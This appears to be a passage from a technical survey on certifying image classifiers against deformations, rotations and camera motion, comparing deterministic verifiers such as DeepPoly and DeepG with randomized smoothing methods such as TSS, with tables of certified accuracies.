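Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using DeepPoly and a mixed-integer verifier limited to five minutes per image. The table shows the percentage of images certified under the ℓ∞ limit for one small convolutional network per dataset. The MNIST network was trained on vector field attacks with δ = 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained with DiffAI against pixel noise only.

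| δ | γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, mixed-integer | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | unlimited | 51 | 97 | 40 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78 | 98 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92 | 98 | 53 | 71 |
| 0.4 | unlimited | 6 | 89 | 31 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 | 91 | 32 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77 | 99 | 37 | 69 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 0 | 76 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 85 | 23 | 47 |
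| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35 | 89 | 27 | 53 |

The largest gain is DeepPoly's rise from 6% to 77% on MNIST at δ = 0.4, but the two figures cover different sets of deformations. A smaller γ allows fewer deformations, which leaves less to prove, and a certificate for γ = 0.001 does not cover a deformation that needs γ = 0.1. The mixed-integer verifier certified 89% of the same images with no smoothness limit, a stronger result than DeepPoly's 77%. It averaged 49 seconds per image, while DeepPoly averaged 12 seconds with γ = 0.001 and less than a second without the limit.

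The smallest γ, 0.001, allows hardly any bending. A row of 28 pixels has 27 steps between its ends, so the displacements at the two ends can differ by at most 0.027 pixels along each axis, and the whole image moves almost as one piece, by less than half a pixel. With γ = 0.1, the displacement can change from −0.5 to 0.5 within ten pixels, which is enough to bend the image. The results for γ = 0.1 are therefore better evidence about free-form deformations, and the gains there are smaller, particularly for DeepPoly on CIFAR-10.

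Another MNIST network shows that the smoothness limit can matter even for an exact verifier. It had the same small architecture but was trained with DiffAI against noise. At δ = 0.5 with unlimited γ, the mixed-integer verifier certified 50% of the images, taking 1.9 seconds on average. No run can have timed out, because all 100 images together took less than the time limit for one. Since the box is exact for greyscale images, each of the other images must have a deformation that fools the network. The certified share rose to 69% with γ = 0.1 and 91% with γ = 0.01. DeepPoly's share rose only from 40% to 44%, so its approximation errors inside this network probably mattered more than the looseness of the box.

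With a smoothness limit, a failed proof is harder to interpret, even when the verifier is exact. The planes enclose the possible pixel values but can also include others, so a counterexample may be an image that no smooth deformation produces.

The share of images certified also depends on the norm because, for the same δ, the ℓ1 limit allows the fewest displacements and the ℓ∞ limit the most. On the DiffAI-trained MNIST network with δ = 0.5 and unlimited γ, the mixed-integer verifier certified 79% of the images for ℓ1, 74% for ℓ2 and 50% for ℓ∞. At δ = 0.9, the shares were 21%, 13% and 5%.

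### A larger network and larger images

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a 108,000-unit residual network for CIFAR-10, trained with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. They set δ to 0.4 and raised the time limit for the mixed-integer verifier to ten minutes.

| Verifier | γ | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | unlimited | 72% | 77 s |
| DeepPoly | 0.1 | 76% | 394 s |
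| Mixed-integer | unlimited | 87% | 446 s |
| Mixed-integer | 0.1 | 89% | 1,168 s |

The smoothness limit added four points for DeepPoly but made it about five times slower. It added two points for the mixed-integer verifier, which became about two and a half times slower.

These percentages are the shares of a network's predictions that the verifier can certify, not certified accuracies. The residual network classifies only 27.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its certified accuracy cannot be much higher than that, however large its certified share is. The CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table is 42.6% accurate, which is also below many of its certified shares.

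Computing the pixel ranges took at most 0.02 seconds per image, even for ImageNet. Computing the planes took 1.6 seconds on average for MNIST, 5 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 236 seconds for ImageNet. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the method "effortlessly scales to large images" and lacks only an ImageNet network robust enough to certify. But these times cover only the description of the input set. A verifier would still have to bound a much larger network, and with a smoothness limit it would also have to solve linear programs with two displacements for every pixel position.

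### Colour images

In a colour image, a displacement changes a pixel's red, green and blue values together, so the box is no longer exact. Suppose a pixel lies between a red neighbour (1, 0, 0) and a blue one (0, 0, 1). As the pixel moves from the red neighbour to the blue one, its colour is (1 − t, 0, t), with t going from 0 to 1. The box bounds each channel separately, so it also contains black (0, 0, 0) and magenta (1, 0, 1), which no displacement between the two neighbours can produce.

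Ruoss and colleagues estimated how much this matters by sampling 10,000 vector fields with δ = 1 and recording the range of each value. The sampled ranges covered 99.10% of the computed ones for MNIST, 98.84% for CIFAR-10 and 98.76% for ImageNet, and they call the bounds "reasonably tight". This shows that the individual ranges are hardly wider than necessary, but the test checks each range separately, so it cannot detect impossible combinations such as the magenta pixel. It is still unknown how many proofs fail because of impossible colours.

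### Why rotations need other tools

Rotations are vector field deformations, but Ruoss and colleagues advise using specialised methods such as DeepG for them. Even a modest rotation moves the corners of an image a long way. Rotating a 28 × 28 image by 30° moves the corner pixels by about 8.6 pixels along one axis. The largest δ in the experiments with smoothness limits is 0.5, which is enough for a rotation of only about 2°.

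Rotations also need a fairly large γ. In a rotation by θ, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by sin θ along one axis, so a rotation of 30° needs γ = 0.5, and γ = 0.001 allows only about 0.06°. This difference is the same everywhere in the image, although Ruoss and colleagues attribute the large γ to a singularity at the centre of rotation.

Limits large enough for a big rotation would also allow a vast number of other deformations, and the network would have to withstand all of them. DeepG avoids this because it covers only the images that varying one angle can produce, plus the slack in its lines. Ruoss and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining the two methods by starting DeepG from their pixel ranges instead of fixed pixel values. A proof would then cover an image that is bent slightly and then rotated.

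### Later work on deformations

The method is available in ERAN, a public verifier from ETH Zurich that handles vector field deformations as well as noise and geometric transformations. Later research has certified other complicated deformations, but often by again describing them with a few shared parameters.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) certifies deformations of point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional object as a list of points. It introduces 3DCertify, which handles rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering. A twist turns each point about an axis by an angle that depends on the point's position along that axis, so the object bends even though one number controls the whole change. Because each point has its own coordinates, the method doesn't need to interpolate between pixels. In one comparison, DeepPoly certified 97.8% of the objects and another verifier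 based on linear bounds certified 95.7%. One version of the method, Taylor3D, also ran on real scans with up to 300,000 points.

Another approach is to learn the parameters. Durand and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hanspal and Lomuscio that represents complex three-dimensional changes as points in a latent space. Each point is a short list of numbers that a trained component translates into changes of the image. The verifier only has to consider ranges of these numbers, which is efficient. However, the method modifies the network, and a proof covers only changes that the trained component can represent.

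Researchers are still studying coordinated changes of this kind. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) notes that verifiers mostly let each input value vary independently, whereas filters and systematic transformations change many values in a related way. It calls this a "significant gap" in existing verification.

*DeformRS* (2021) certifies classifiers against vector fields themselves, using randomized smoothing instead of bounds on the network. Randomized smoothing here means classifying many randomly deformed copies of an image. *3DeformRS* (2022) applies the same idea to point clouds.

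## Can randomized smoothing certify spatial transformations?

Bounding the values inside a network gets harder as the network grows, and methods that rely on such bounds have not yet certified rotations of full-sized ImageNet photographs. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image, takes the most common prediction, and derives a guarantee from how strongly that prediction outnumbers the others.

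### A vote over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, run f on the result, and repeat this many times. This noise is random, unlike a noise perturbation. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return for the noisy image.

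Let p be a lower bound on the probability of that class. If p is above ½, g gives the same class to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". The true probability may be slightly below 0.9, so the program uses a lower bound of 0.897, which has a 0.1% chance of being too high. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so R is about 0.63.

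The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier that suffers most from this has a flat class boundary at right angles to δ, with a share p of the original cloud on the "cat" side. After the move, the share on that side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which reaches ½ exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

This argument holds for any architecture of f, so Cohen and colleagues could use ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet. They trained it on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

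| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

### What the guarantee covers

A smoothing certificate is based on a random sample, so it can be false. In these experiments, the chance of this was at most 0.1% per image, which would allow about ten false certificates in 10,000 attempts. Lowering this limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the "cat" example, the radius is still 0.63 when the limit is one in a million.

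The change of classifier matters more, because the certificate applies only to g, and a system that runs f once per image gets no guarantee from it. Running g means using f to classify many randomly perturbed copies of each image and taking a vote, which only estimates g's answer. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie, even with changes inside the certified radius.

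Certification needs far more copies than prediction. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of copies also limits the radius R, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 get the same class.

### The same limit on movement

R is still a distance between pixel values. Shifting the black-and-white edge from the earlier section by t pixels changes the image by 5.3t in the ℓ2 norm, so a radius of 0.63 covers a shift of 0.12 pixels. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the same shift changes the image by about 26t, so even the largest radius in the table covers a shift of about 0.12 pixels.

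A better analysis of the same vote could not certify changes larger than R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any such change, some base classifier would produce the same vote but cause g to change its answer. Certifying larger movements therefore requires either a different kind of randomness or votes at more than one image.

### Sampling angles

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) replace random pixel noise with random rotations. Their program rotates the image by many angles β, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, runs f on each rotated copy, and returns the most common label.

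Suppose an attacker has already rotated the image by γ. If a rotation by γ followed by one by β equals a single rotation by β + γ, the attack only moves the mean of the random angles from 0 to γ. The same formula then applies with angles in place of pixel values, and it gives a radius in degrees. With σ = 30° and p = 0.897, the radius is about 38°. For shifts, the radius is a length in pixels.

The argument needs the condition

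T_β(T_γ(x)) = T_{β+γ}(x),

where T_β is the transformation with parameter β. Interpolation breaks it. Take a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0 and shift it half a pixel to the right, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5. Shifting it back gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The two shifts add up to zero, but the image has changed by 0.61 in the ℓ2 norm. Rotations have the same problem.

Smoothing that ignores this problem is still a useful defence, but it gives no guarantee. Fischer and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30°. Voting over 1,000 rotated copies of each image raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet.

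### A second layer of smoothing

To get a certificate, Fischer and colleagues bound the interpolation error, the ℓ2 distance between T_β(T_γ(x)) and T_{β+γ}(x), by E. They then replace f with a classifier that is itself smoothed with pixel noise. If this classifier's certified radius is at least E, it gives both images the same class, so the argument about angles holds even though the images differ.

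The error depends on the random angle β and the attacker's angle γ. The program samples β and uses interval arithmetic to cover all permitted values of γ. Sampling leaves a small chance that the error exceeds E, and the program subtracts that chance from p. To keep E small, it also blurs the image and darkens everything outside a central circle.

Every random angle now needs its own vote over noisy copies, so the number of classifier runs is the number of angles times the number of noisy copies per angle. The table gives results for rotated test images, and the times include the search for E.

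| Data | Rotation | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 37% | 750,000 | 144 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 22% | 750,000 | 174 s |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 16% | 500,000 | 470 s |

These figures replaced those in the conference version after the researchers fixed a bug. For the ImageNet row, covering all of the attacker's angles took too much computation, so the program tried ten random ones. Formally, that certificate holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

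In a related experiment with a fixed E, certified accuracy at 30° was 6% on ImageNet but 50% on a ten-class subset with images of the same size, so image size was not the main obstacle. The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which is much easier with ten classes than with a thousand.

Fischer and colleagues also noticed a problem with images that arrive already rotated. With pixel noise, a large enough certified ball around the received image also contains the original, which is why Wong and Kolter's detector works. But rotating a received image back does not recover the original, so a rotation certificate for the received image, including one from DeepG, does not prove that the original has the same class.

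Their solution computes a range for each pixel that covers every original that could have produced the received image, then bounds the interpolation error for all of them. It certified that the class was unchanged for 81% of attacked MNIST images after rotations of up to 10° and for 59% after shifts of up to one pixel along each axis.

### Covering the path with balls

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Weber et al., 2021) divides transformations into two classes. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur, changes of brightness and contrast, and shifts by whole pixels are resolvable, so the program can sample their parameters directly. The shifts need no interpolation because the program rounds them to whole pixels and fills the gaps with a mirror image of the border. The certificates therefore don't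 cover a shift of half a pixel.

Rotations and scalings belong to the other class, which they call differentially resolvable. Here the program goes back to pixel noise but holds a vote at many points along the path of rotated images:

1. It rotates the image by evenly spaced angles across the whole range. In one CIFAR-10 setting there are 556.
2. It computes a bound M on the ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these samples.
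3. It runs the method of Cohen and colleagues at each sample and checks that the class is correct and that R is larger than M.

If all the checks succeed, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball. In the shifted-edge example, a ball of radius 0.63 covers only 0.12 pixels of movement in either direction, but five such balls, centred at shifts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cover a whole pixel of movement. None of them contains the uniform grey picture that made one large ball useless.

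The bound M must also hold between the sampled angles. The program measures distances at about 200 finer steps in each gap and uses a limit on how fast those distances can change, much as DeepG does for its lines. This involves only image processing, so it takes less than two seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and the result can be used with any network.

The votes take longer, because one image could need 5.6 million network runs, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles. But the program stops sampling at an angle once R is provably larger than M, and rejects the image at the first angle that fails. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

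Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each collection. The last row gives results for rotation combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and noise with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 range | Certified accuracy | ImageNet range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-pixel shift | up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% |
| Rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | | |
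| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | ±30% | 26.4% |
| Rotation, brightness and noise | ±30° | 55.2% | ±30° | 26.6% |

Unlike the ImageNet result of Fischer and colleagues, the 30.4% holds against an attacker who picks the worst angle. But the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was much lower than an undefended network's, at 46.2% compared with 74.4%. The strongest rotation attacks left the two about equal, lowering the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 37.8% and the undefended network's to 37.0%. Under scaling attacks, the undefended network was much more accurate, at 49.8% compared with 36.4%. The smoothed classifier did better under attack in all the other tests. Under the strongest attacks, its accuracy was 69.2% for ImageNet shifts, compared with 46.2% for the undefended network, and 36.4% for rotation combined with brightness and noise, compared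 with 14.0%.

*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations that are not resolvable, such as pixelation. It matches TSS on several simple transformations, but its certified accuracy is lower on the harder ones.

### Smoothing and deterministic proofs on the same task

Rotations of CIFAR-10 images allow a rough comparison. The DeepG figures come from Li and colleagues, who limited it to 1,000 seconds per image.

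| Method | Kind of guarantee | ±10° | ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | certain, for the network itself | 62.5% | 10.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | certain, for the network itself | 63.2% | |
| Fischer and colleagues | high probability, for the smoothed classifier | 37% | 22% |
| TSS | high probability, for the smoothed classifier | 70.6% | 63.6% |

At ±10°, TSS leads the deterministic methods by a margin small enough to be due to differences between the networks, since each method used networks trained to suit it. Yang and colleagues' verifier also takes less than half a second per image. At ±30°, TSS is far ahead of DeepG.

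Smoothing's advantage in network size is clearer. TSS gives guarantees for ImageNet classifiers, while GeoRobust's higher figures on ImageNet are only estimates. Pei and colleagues' method of checking every possible image also works on ImageNet, but Fischer and colleagues note that it covered only rotations of up to 2° and images computed without bilinear interpolation. For small networks with suitable training, a deterministic proof is usually preferable because it has no sampling error and the deployed network needs to run only once per image.

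### Moving cameras

Smoothing can also cover camera movement. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu and colleagues (2022) sample camera positions instead of angles in the image plane. They introduce MetaRoom, a collection of indoor scenes with dense three-dimensional maps that let a program compute the view from a slightly different position. They report a certified accuracy of 81.7% for camera movements of up to 0.1 metres forwards or backwards.

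Computing a new view for every random camera position is slow. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu et al., 2023) avoids much of this computation by adding the randomness in pixel space, and reaches about 80% certified accuracy with only 30% of the projected views.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that probabilistic guarantees are inadequate for safety-critical uses because they can produce false certificates, and proposes a deterministic method. So far, deterministic tests on these scenes have used tiny movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a MetaRoom benchmark for networks of four and six layers, with movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025°. The range of 0.1 metres is 10,000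 times as large. The benchmark's designers chose these radii, so the radii don't show the largest movements verifiers can handle. Durand and colleagues certified much larger movements for flat scenes.

### Noise shaped by the data

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) gets its randomness from computer-generated views of a radar image and takes a vote over them. This improved accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images, but accuracy under attack does not certify robustness.

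Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) do provide certificates in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They criticise methods like TSS for covering only transformations fixed in advance. Their program finds the 500 training images most similar to the input and measures how they vary. It then adds more noise in directions where these images differ a lot and little or none elsewhere. The certified region is an ellipsoid stretched along the directions of large variation.

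When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, this raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 45% to 92%. The comparison favours the new method for two reasons. The program multiplies σ by the variation among the similar images, so the same σ can add much less total noise. The base classifier was also not trained on noisy images, and ordinary smoothing needs that training at high noise levels. The test used only 100 images.

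The ellipsoid contains only changes that are combinations of differences among the 500 similar images. A rotation of the input will usually lie at least partly outside it, and the certificate then does not apply. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for the original image, but a deployed system that receives only the altered image would find a different set of similar images and compute a different shape.
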